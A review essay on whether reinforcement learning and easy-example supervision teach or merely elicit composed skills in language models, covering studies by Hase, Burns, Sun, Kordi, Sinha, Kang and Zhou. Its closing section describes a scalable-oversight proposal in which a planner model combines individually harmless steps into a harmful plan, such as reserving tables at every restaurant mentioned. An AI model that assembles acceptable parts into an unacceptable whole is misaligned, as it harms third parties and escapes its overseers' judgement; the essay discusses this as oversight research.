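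After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems before RL and about 18% afterwards. But when RL was repeated with a different random seed, which changes things like the order of the training examples, the same 4-billion-token model barely improved, even though its reward during training was almost the same. This problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens. From then on, RL alone did as well on pass@1 as SFT on worked solutions followed by RL.

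RL was less effective on the harder problems of MATH, so Bansal and colleagues tried two changes to pre-training. A model four times as large, trained on the same text, scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training made its gain from RL substantially larger.

The added text included over a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, so it contained worked examples of the required combinations as well as primitives. It is unclear which of these the model needed. Training with 10 billion added tokens about the same theorems, but without worked solutions, would help show how much the solutions mattered.

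Bansal and colleagues also propose an explanation for the finding that RL makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. When they applied RL directly to the pre-trained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same questions (SFT), RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT, not RL, causes the narrowing. A separate SFT stage cannot explain Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics, because their main comparisons had none before RL. Yue's base models also often caught up with the RL-trained models only after more than 32 attempts, so Bansal and colleagues might have seen the same pattern with a larger k. However, if the pre-training or mid-training of Yue's models included many solved problems, it could have had the same effect as SFT.

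### From small models to large ones

None of the models trained from scratch in these studies had more than 4 billion parameters, and many were trained on little except mathematics. *Echo Chamber* shows why details from such models may not carry over. When pre-training included all three sets of solved problems, RL led the 150-million-parameter model to write programs and the 1-billion-parameter model to write prose, even though prose was the larger model's rarest format before RL and was less accurate than its programs. Both models converged on one format, but predicting the larger model's format from the small model's results would have given the wrong answer.

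The 1% threshold that Zhang and colleagues found is also unlikely to apply to a large model. Their model could learn about a new setting only from problems in that setting. Web text describes zoos, schools and cities in many other contexts, so a model trained on it may need no solved problems about them. Web text also contains many kinds of practice at combining skills, from recipes to computer programs. Pre-training probably has to match the target task less closely than results from small models trained on one kind of problem suggest.

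On the other hand, nobody can check which combinations were already in a web-trained model's training data, which is the main reason for using small models. Open models allow a partial check at larger sizes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from many points in its pre-training, up to 3.9 trillion tokens, and from its mid-training. But successive copies from pre-training differ mainly in how much text they were trained on. To separate primitives from habits and worked examples, researchers would have to remove one of the three from the text and train a large model again, which would be expensive.

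## Whether training on easy problems carries over to hard ones

Hase offered his conjecture to explain the finding that a few easy questions with correct answers prepared Llama-2 and other language models of its time for hard questions almost as well as hard examples did. A later study of newer models found much weaker carry-over, but it defined "hard" differently and compared the trained models with a different baseline.

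### Easy and hard versions of four tests

Hase and colleagues took four public sets of questions with known answers, split each into easy and hard questions, and pretended that nobody could label the hard ones. The sets were ARC (school science), part of MMLU (high-school and college science and mathematics), GSM8K (math word problems), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining facts). For example, answering whether Aristotle used a laptop requires knowing roughly when he lived and when laptops appeared.

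They measured hardness in seven ways. Six reflect how people see a question: its school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking it calls for, its length, the length of its answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly a group of smaller language models predicts the right answer. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, but the model's accuracy fell as hardness rose by almost every measure.

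The main model was Llama-2-70b, straight from pre-training. Hase and colleagues supervised it in three ways:

- They put eight or ten examples in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 160 examples.
- They trained a *linear probe* on 160 examples. This is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and leaves the model itself unchanged.

### The supervision gap

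To compare easy with hard supervision, they defined the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions: after supervision on easy examples, after supervision on hard examples, and with no supervision. An SGR of 100% means easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means the easy examples did not help.

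On GSM8K, Llama-2-70b solved 28.2% of the hard problems when the prompt contained hard examples and 23.7% when it contained easy ones. Without examples, it solved 4.8% of the whole set. If we substitute that figure for its unsupervised score on the hard problems, the SGR is (23.7 − 4.8) / (28.2 − 4.8), or 81%, compared with the published estimate of 79%. The table gives the published estimates for prompting, with 95% confidence intervals.

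| Questions | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. This result held for other measures of hardness, including the one based on smaller models. On MMLU, it also held for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

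The intervals are very wide for three of the four sets because only 333 to 603 hard questions were available. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the estimates are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. When Hase and colleagues tested on questions of every difficulty, the intervals narrowed and the estimates rose to between 87% and 100%, but those tests included the easy questions.

The gap was also small on two of the sets. Llama-2-70b answered 86% of ARC questions correctly without examples and 92% with ten. On MMLU, its score rose from 48% to 57%. An SGR near 100% therefore means that easy examples supplied nearly all of a gain of six to nine percentage points. The model achieved most of its score on these tests without any supervision, which fits Hase's view that its ability came mostly from pre-training. It also means that supervision of either kind had little opportunity to affect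 the results.

A model can perform poorly even when SGR is high. On GSM8K, easy examples gave 79% of the benefit of hard ones, but the model still failed more than three quarters of the hard problems. Hase and colleagues therefore see no conflict with Dziri's finding that GPT-3 failed on multiplications larger than those it had trained on. Dziri measured how many problems the model solved, while SGR compares the benefit of training on easy examples with the benefit of training on hard ones.

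### Longer chains and wider gaps

The two lowest estimates in the table are for the sets in which "hard" means more reasoning steps, which is close to composition depth. With fine-tuning, easy-to-hard generalisation was also worse on GSM8K than on the other three sets, where SGR stayed between 70% and 100%. Hase said on AXRP that it was plausible, with some caveats, that the gap grows when a model learns from short reasoning problems and has to solve longer ones.

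Even the easy GSM8K problems have two or three steps, so every worked example shows the model how to combine operations. The result is therefore compatible with the view that models need practice at combining them. It shows that worked examples with few steps help with problems that need more, but it does not show whether single-step examples would help too.

Carry-over also shrank as the gap in school grade between training and test questions grew. On college questions, training on high-school examples gave an SGR of 97%, eighth-grade examples 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Third-grade science still gave more than half the benefit of college science.

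### Questions about cheese

Easy examples might help because they teach the model something about the subject, or because they show it that it should answer multiple-choice questions correctly. To separate these two explanations, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as "Which is usually yellow?" with cheese, an apple, a carrot and bread as the options. On AXRP, Hase estimated that these prompts explained "somewhere around half" of the effect of easy supervision, but warned that the measurement was noisy.

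He concluded that easy examples get the model to answer truthfully and show it which subject it is working in. Neither effect teaches the model a new skill. A model that improves at college science after reading about the colour of cheese must already have known the science, so this control is some of the best evidence in the study for elicitation.

However, format alone was not enough. All the prompts for a given test had the same format, yet accuracy depended on how difficult their examples were. Hard StrategyQA examples did not help Llama-2-70b when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The control covered only answers without written reasoning on MMLU and StrategyQA, so it does not show how much trivial prompts would help with a long chain of steps.

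Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, a developer can afford twice as many easy ones. In experiments with linear probes, the larger easy set usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Training on easy examples also worked better on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

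### Clean labels against noisy ones

People can usually label easy questions correctly but make mistakes on hard ones. A developer can therefore train a model only on reliable answers to easy questions, or on answers to all questions, including the wrong ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the second option in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The small model stands in for a human supervising a more capable system.

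Their measure looks like SGR but starts from the supervisor's own accuracy:

PGR = (Student − Supervisor) / (Ceiling − Supervisor)

PGR stands for performance gap recovered, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the large model scores 70% before this training, and the ceiling is 80%. If training with partial supervision brings the large model to 72%, PGR is 60% but SGR is only 20%, because PGR includes the 10 points by which the model already beat the supervisor. Hase used the model's accuracy before this training as his baseline because pre-trained models given no examples sometimes do better than laypeople.

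Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor it was about 25%, and rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers.
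- On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.
- On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also compared training on easy and hard data, using a model-based measure of hardness. Hase said on AXRP that they used the same labelling set-up as he did and that their results were also quite positive. He suspected that clean labels are especially helpful. One possible reason is that a student trained on noisy labels can learn its supervisor's mistakes, whereas correct answers to easy questions contain none.

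### A grader trained on easy mathematics

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns to grade solutions to easy problems might also grade solutions to hard ones well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They used the questions and solutions from levels 1 to 3, but only the questions from levels 4 and 5.

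They trained two models on the easy problems, one to write solutions and one to grade each step of a solution. For a new problem, the first model writes many solutions and the grader scores them. *Weighted voting* then adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions scoring 0.1 each give the answer 12 and two scoring 0.8 each give 15, a simple majority picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15 by 1.6 to 0.3.

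Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on easy problems reached 52.5% on MATH500 with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem. The best result from majority voting over 256 solutions, among models trained on easy problems, was 46.0%, though the extra solutions may explain some of the difference. The grader also helped with programming. A model trained on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one random attempt and 10.7% when a grader trained on the same problems chose among 16 attempts.

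This fits Hase's view of the primitives better than any claim about composing. A step in a hard solution is often the same algebra as a step in an easy one, and the grader only has to check whether the step is correct, not choose it. Good grading on hard problems therefore suggests that knowledge of individual steps carries over well, even when the ability to combine them does not.

Sun and colleagues then used the grader to provide rewards in RL, so that the model could train on hard questions without anyone having to answer them first. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model given one attempt per problem.

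| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then RL on easy questions, rewarding final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| The same, then RL on all questions, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that supervision on easy problems alone beat imitation of the full set, with 34.0% overall against 31.4%. But RL with the grader added almost ten points on the easy problems and only one on the hard ones, or about three of some 260 problems. With another set of training solutions, it solved about seven more hard problems. The weighted voting experiment is much better evidence than the RL experiment that the grader works on hard problems.

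The table also shows a problem with SGR. Imitating hard solutions in addition to easy ones did not improve the score on hard problems, so hard supervision had no advantage for easy supervision to recover. Sun and colleagues chose not to use SGR because training on easy problems alone sometimes gave better results than training on all of them.

### Difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They argue that people are poor judges of what language models find hard, so they worked out difficulty from the answers of thousands of models on a public leaderboard. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, with the models as the students. In its simplest form, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

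P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, from whichever values best explain the answers.

They applied it to six sets of questions, including ARC, GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They divided each set into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. Then they fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

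The further a group's difficulty was from that of the training group, the less the models usually improved on it. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups but much less with those of medium difficulty or harder. Some models scored lower on distant groups than they had before training. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. On ARC, training made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the gains carried over moderately to other groups for the Qwen models but mostly not at all for the Llama models.

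Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation. They acknowledge one point of agreement with Hase's results, that carry-over falls when the difficulty gap is large enough.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. A third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball in the direction it is moving was in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, and an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was in the easiest tenth. If many questions that humans label "hard" are easy for models, good results on them are not evidence that training on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

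This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high SGRs when they defined hardness by the errors of smaller models. The human and model scales also agree fairly well on GSM8K, where the number of reasoning steps correlates with difficulty for models at 0.49. Yet GSM8K is one of the tests where the two studies are hardest to reconcile, at least for the Llama models.

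The baselines probably matter as much. Hase's main model had only been pre-trained, and its GSM8K score rose from 4.8% to 56% with eight examples of mixed difficulty. Kordi's models had already been through extensive post-training, which had presumably brought out most of what a few examples could. Suppose such a model scores 80% without further training, 79% after easy examples and 81% after hard ones. Training on easy examples fails by Kordi's standard, with an SGR of −100%, even though the easy-trained and hard-trained models differ by only two points. ARC may be a case like this. If no group of ARC questions improves the model, then it has little left to learn from them, and the result does not show that training on easy questions works less well than training on hard ones.

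Kordi and colleagues also changed their models far more than Hase did with his prompts. They updated every weight over five passes through a group of questions, and some groups had fewer than a hundred. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score significantly, so they used correct solutions written by models instead. This suggests that fine-tuning can lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which may explain some of the scores below the untrained baseline.

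But carry-over does seem to fade with difficulty on MMLU-Pro, where training on the easiest questions helps with slightly harder ones and then helps less and less as the questions get harder. Damage alone would not explain this. Whether this pattern counts against Hase's conjecture depends on why models fail the hardest questions. If a model lacks a fact or a primitive that a question needs, easy examples cannot bring it out, and the conjecture predicts failure. If the model has every primitive but cannot combine them, the failure counts against the conjecture. A difficulty score based on right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to test the primitives behind each hard question separately, as Qu did with f and g.

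### The same procedure in another form

Problems can also look different but require the same steps. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems in which some steps have to wait for others. In one problem about mowing a lawn, getting the mower out takes 5 minutes, checking the petrol 5, checking the parts 15, starting the mower 5 and mowing 60. The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 85 minutes rather than the 90 minutes the steps add up to. To find it, the solver has to compare the chains of dependent steps and take the longest.

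The researchers wrote each problem in three forms: an everyday description, a graph given as lists of steps and durations, and Python code with its input. They trained models on one form and tested them on all three.

Training on graphs or code, with either RL or several kinds of SFT, did not reliably help with the everyday descriptions. After RL on graphs alone, a model with 1.5 billion parameters added up all the times in the descriptions, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. Larger models and models from other families showed the same general pattern.

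When Lin and colleagues instead kept the form the same and trained models on smaller problems, every method improved accuracy on larger ones, and RL did best. So these models carried a procedure over to larger problems more easily than to problems that looked different. A sceptic would predict roughly this, since the everyday descriptions require the same comparison of chains.

A defender of Hase's conjecture can reply that the descriptions require one more primitive, recognising the structure of dependencies in ordinary text. Results from further training support this. The small model solved 78.2% of the everyday problems after 40 steps of RL on graphs followed by 40 on descriptions, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on descriptions alone. If graph practice had taught it only how to handle graphs, halving its practice on descriptions should have lowered its score. The order mattered, as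 the model solved 43.1% when it trained on descriptions first. Starting with code instead of graphs did not help, apparently because the model learned little from code.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether a model's success on a problem depends more on training on one very similar problem or on many moderately similar ones. The closest matches predicted success slightly better, with a correlation of 0.24 against 0.18 when models were trained and tested on descriptions. The researchers tried many versions of both measures and reported the best of each, so this small difference means little.

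### Misleading cues and questions with no right answer

Easy examples can also teach a model a rule that works on them but fails elsewhere. If every true statement in the examples is short and every false one is long, a model could learn to judge length instead of truth. Standard tests rarely contain such misleading patterns, so high scores on them may make easy supervision look more effective than it is in practice.

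In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. They also tested methods that use no labels. All the methods had to judge each answer without written reasoning.

The probe and the label-free methods can carry over well from comparing numbers to ordinary GSM8K. The researchers then added differences in sycophancy, punctuation or tense that were unrelated to whether a solution was correct. The more noticeable the added feature, the worse the methods did. LIAR, a set of political statements, already contains this kind of distraction. Most methods picked up a statement's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt clearly asked about truth.

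A further test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factually correct answer. A good method would give these claims a middling score, but the methods often gave them scores at least as confident as those for the mathematics. One method repeatedly put the model's own earlier answers into the prompt as examples, and the model came to label all the liberal claims as correct.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining easy labels with label-free training, and combining several probes. These combinations sometimes helped, but no method reliably did well. They note that the mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, and they did not test fine-tuning the whole model, so Hase's strongest results may be less fragile than the results from these probes.

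Adding examples labelled "indeterminate" to the easy training set may fix the failures on political claims. A probe trained only on true and false statements about numbers has seen no examples that call for a middling score. Such examples would be easy to label, because people can often tell that a question has no agreed answer even when they could not solve a hard problem in the same field. Canavan and colleagues used these labels only in the versions that had correct answers for the target task, so it is not yet known whether the effect of including a few among the easy examples would carry over.

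## How to forecast success on hard tasks

Nobody can calculate SGR for a task whose hard problems have no answer key, because the calculation needs correct answers to those problems both to train the comparison model and to grade the test. A developer who wants to use a model on such a task therefore has to forecast its success from other measurements, such as its accuracy on single steps, its results on tasks with known answers, or a rating of what the new task demands.

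### Multiplying step accuracies

The simplest way to forecast success on a task is to treat it as a chain of n steps and assume that the model has the same probability p of getting each step right. Its chance of completing the chain is then p^n. For ten steps, that chance is about 60% if p is 95% and about 90% if p is 99%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues turn this formula around in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The length H of the chain that a model completes with probability s is

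H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model has an even chance of completing about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps it can complete at those odds. A gain that barely shows on a test of single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

This sensitivity also makes the forecast uncertain. Suppose a model makes two mistakes in 200 single steps. Its estimated accuracy is 99%, which gives a forecast of 37% for a 100-step chain. But the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 96.4% to 99.88%, so the forecast could be anything from 3% to 89%.

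Even when the step accuracies are exact, their product can be a wrong estimate of the success rate. Errors may cluster in certain problems. If a model's step accuracy is 99% on half the problems and 91% on the other half, the average is 95%, which gives a predicted success rate of 21% on 30-step chains. The model will complete about 40%, nearly all of them in the easier half. Models can also correct their mistakes. A model that makes a mistake in 5% of steps but immediately repairs four out of five of them has an effective accuracy of 99%, so it completes ten steps 90% of the time, rather than the predicted 60%.

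The formula overestimates success when choosing the next step is the hard part. A model that chooses the right step 80% of the time and performs it correctly 99% of the time will complete about 10% of ten-step chains. A test of primitive coverage would not detect this problem, because its prompts specify which operation to perform.

If a model never recovers from a wrong step, its chance of solving a task is exactly the product of its chances of getting each step right after getting all the earlier steps right. Most forecasts instead use the model's accuracy on isolated steps. Giving the model correct partial solutions and testing it on the next step produces better estimates, but someone has to know those partial solutions.

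### Long chains of simple additions

Sinha and colleagues measured how far real models depart from the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the prompt named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −5, the totals are 17 and then 12. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

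The first models tested were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would complete 15 turns 86% of the time, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when their first-turn accuracy was about the same.

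Part of the reason is that accuracy declined from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy had still fallen by turn 100, but less so in larger models, and models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more wrong answers, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

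Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes a model more likely to make others, cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters for tasks in which the model can recover from mistakes. On these tasks, a forecast that allows for self-correction but assumes independent errors will be too high.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked through each turn from scratch. Removing old turns from the history helped models that did not reason first, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

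In a further test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even the largest models could not add more than six with 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the product rule, these lengths imply about one error in every 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. All three models would probably have scored perfectly on a test of 200 single steps.

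These results provide little evidence about tasks in which the model has to find the plan. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where the model may have many possible actions and more than one correct plan.

### Measurements before reinforcement learning

A developer may also want to know how well a model will do after more training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements of a fine-tuned model that predict its accuracy after RL. They trained hundreds of models, mainly versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and averaged their results over seven mathematics tests. The project took more than a million GPU hours.

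A model's pass@1 after fine-tuning can be a misleading predictor of how well it will do after RL. Fine-tuning for eight passes over the same examples gave a higher pass@1 than two passes, but a visibly worse result after RL. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions also raised pass@1 quickly, because they were closest to what the model already wrote, but the resulting models gained less from RL than models trained on solutions of varied length.

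Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors, *generalisation loss* and pass@64. Generalisation loss measures how badly the fine-tuned model predicts worked solutions it has not trained on. It rises when a model has fitted its training examples too closely. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the models by their accuracy after RL, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

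| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Generalisation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Generalisation loss has no entries in the last two rows because losses on different kinds of examples are not comparable.

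Predicting a model's score was harder than ranking the models. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half the models and used it to predict the scores of the other half. When they varied the number of examples and passes, pass@1 explained 57% of the variation in the Llama models' final accuracy, and pass@64 explained 87%. For Mistral, pass@64 explained only 57% (standard error 32 points), while generalisation loss explained 79% (standard error 26 points). When they varied the choice of examples, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation for Llama and 98% for Mistral.

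Qwen3-4B did not follow the pattern. Fine-tuning raised its score substantially, but its accuracy after RL stayed about the same no matter how many examples it had trained on, and repeated passes made the final result worse. Kang and colleagues report this as an exception and did not include Qwen3 in their test of the predictors.

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) cites evidence for the opposite view, that a stronger fine-tuned model consistently ends up better after RL. Kang's results partly support this view. The correlation between pass@1 before and after RL was 0.69 or higher, so models with better scores usually stayed ahead, but the model with the highest score before RL was typically not the best afterwards.

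RL needs occasional successes to reward, which may explain why pass@64 predicts its result. For the same reason, pass@64 is least informative when it is zero. Qu's Gemma and Qwen models that had seen no compositions both scored zero, but RL then helped only Gemma.

A developer can't directly measure either of the better predictors on unlabelled tasks, because pass@64 requires someone to mark the answers and generalisation loss requires worked solutions. The developer could measure them on easier problems, but would have to assume that the model with the best prospects on those problems also has the best prospects on the hard ones.

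### Matching abilities to demands

Rating what a question demands does not require a correct answer. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built forecasts from such ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales, most of which cover a kind of reasoning or knowledge, such as logic or natural science. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A rating of 0 means the question does not require the ability, and the top rating is "5 or above".

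They then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Together, these abilities form the model's profile. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

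For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. To test forecasts on unfamiliar material, they left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the classifier's training. The averages in the table give more weight to the stronger models. The comparison method is a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question.

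| Questions | Ratings, average | Fine-tuned language model, average | Ratings, GPT-4o | Ratings, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did better on new ones. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A developer could therefore trust a forecast of the average score on a large set of questions more than a forecast for any one of them.

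Forecasts for o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, became much worse on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the collection has too few very hard questions. Even at level 5, the best models often succeeded, so the classifier had little evidence about where they fail. This is a serious weakness for forecasting success on tasks harder than those in existing tests.

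Two of the scales relate closely to the dispute about composition. *Volume* rises with the time a competent person would need to read and complete the task. Ten easy additions marked as a single item are harder than one addition, although none of them requires more mathematical ability. The product rule describes this situation. *Atypicality* measures how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared online or in textbooks. A sceptic would expect this rating to matter a great deal.

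None of the scales measures how well a model combines the abilities that the other scales measure. A classifier trained on whole questions can learn how often a model succeeds at the combinations of demands in its training data, but not necessarily at new ones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their questions cover too few combinations of demands, which would explain why the forecasts are less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

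The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but Microsoft is one of the organisations behind the work, so this is not independent validation. The figure is also hard to interpret. Always predicting success would have been right for 71% of GPT-4o's answers in the original collection. The 88% may not even be the share of correct forecasts, because it is close to the AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks in the 2025 version (0.88 and 0.87).

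### Tasks a model may know and tasks that are new

All these methods were developed on questions with known answers. Whether they work on unlabelled tasks depends on which of two situations, described by Hase on AXRP, applies. In the first, a developer has good reason to think that a very capable model can already do the task and only needs to steer it. Hase found the easy-to-hard results promising for this case, as long as test questions with hidden answers are a fair substitute for questions that people cannot answer. In the second, the task is truly novel. Nobody knows how to do it, and nothing about the training data suggests that the model does.

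Filan objected that the experiments may represent only cases where a model has already learned what the hard task requires. An AI trained to run a company, for example, would have to do things it had not already learned to do. If easy questions helped Llama-2 only because it had already learned college science, we can learn little from its success about such an AI.

The way researchers make benchmarks strengthens Filan's objection. Hard questions usually have reliable labels because somebody could solve them, and people who can solve such problems tend to write about them. Labelled questions therefore come mostly from subjects that pre-training text covers well, and a method that forecasts success on them may measure how much the model already knows. Invented operations such as f and g avoid this problem but are much simpler than the tasks developers care about.

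The three positions make different forecasts for a novel task. Suppose the task has ten steps that nobody has combined before, and the model performs each step in isolation with 99% accuracy. If Hase's conjecture holds for novel tasks, a few easier examples should bring the model close to the 90% that the product rule gives. A much lower result would suggest that one of the primitives is weaker than it seemed. Hase was more cautious about novel tasks.

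If composing is a skill that needs its own practice, 90% is closer to an upper limit. The model's success at chaining other primitives would give a better forecast. If it completes half of five-step chains of unrelated operations, it should complete about a quarter of ten-step chains. More practice with unrelated chains should also improve its chances on the new task.

A sceptic would give less weight to the model's scores on the individual skills and on other chains of skills, and more to how closely the task resembles anything in the training data. If nothing there resembles it, the sceptic would predict failure, however high those scores are. Developers could compare these forecasts on newly invented tasks whose answers a program can calculate, before relying on any of them for tasks where nobody can check the result.

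### When good parts make a bad whole

For some tasks, we also need to forecast whether the model will behave acceptably while solving them. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) proposes a way to supervise models on tasks too complex for people to judge. A powerful model, the planner, divides a task into smaller ones. A second model, about as capable as a person and trained to follow human values, solves each small task and judges the solution. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward in RL depends on this check and on the second model's judgements.

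This training includes no judgement of whether the complete solution respects human values. The proposal therefore relies on what Mai and colleagues call the *part-to-complete generalisation hypothesis*, that a planner whose partial solutions are well behaved will also learn to combine them into a well-behaved whole. They expect this to hold to some extent, because the planner may understand the intention behind the judgements, but their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments.

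Their own example shows that multiplying the chances that each part of a plan is acceptable can miss harm caused by how the plan repeats and orders those parts. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It can ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table, and each of these operations is harmless on its own. A good plan asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and makes one booking. A bad plan uses the same operations but books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions before looking for one that suits the whole group, which leaves many restaurants with tables reserved for people who will not come.

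Mai and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- *Restricting how the planner can combine parts.* Forbidding a loop inside another loop would have ruled out the bad restaurant plan as they wrote it. But such a rule could also rule out good plans for other tasks.
- *Keeping the parts reasonably complex.* If every part is trivial, most of the important decisions move into the combination, which nobody judges.
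- *Summarising the whole solution.* The human-level model could judge a summary even if it could not follow every detail. It would then matter whether the summary mentioned the extra bookings.

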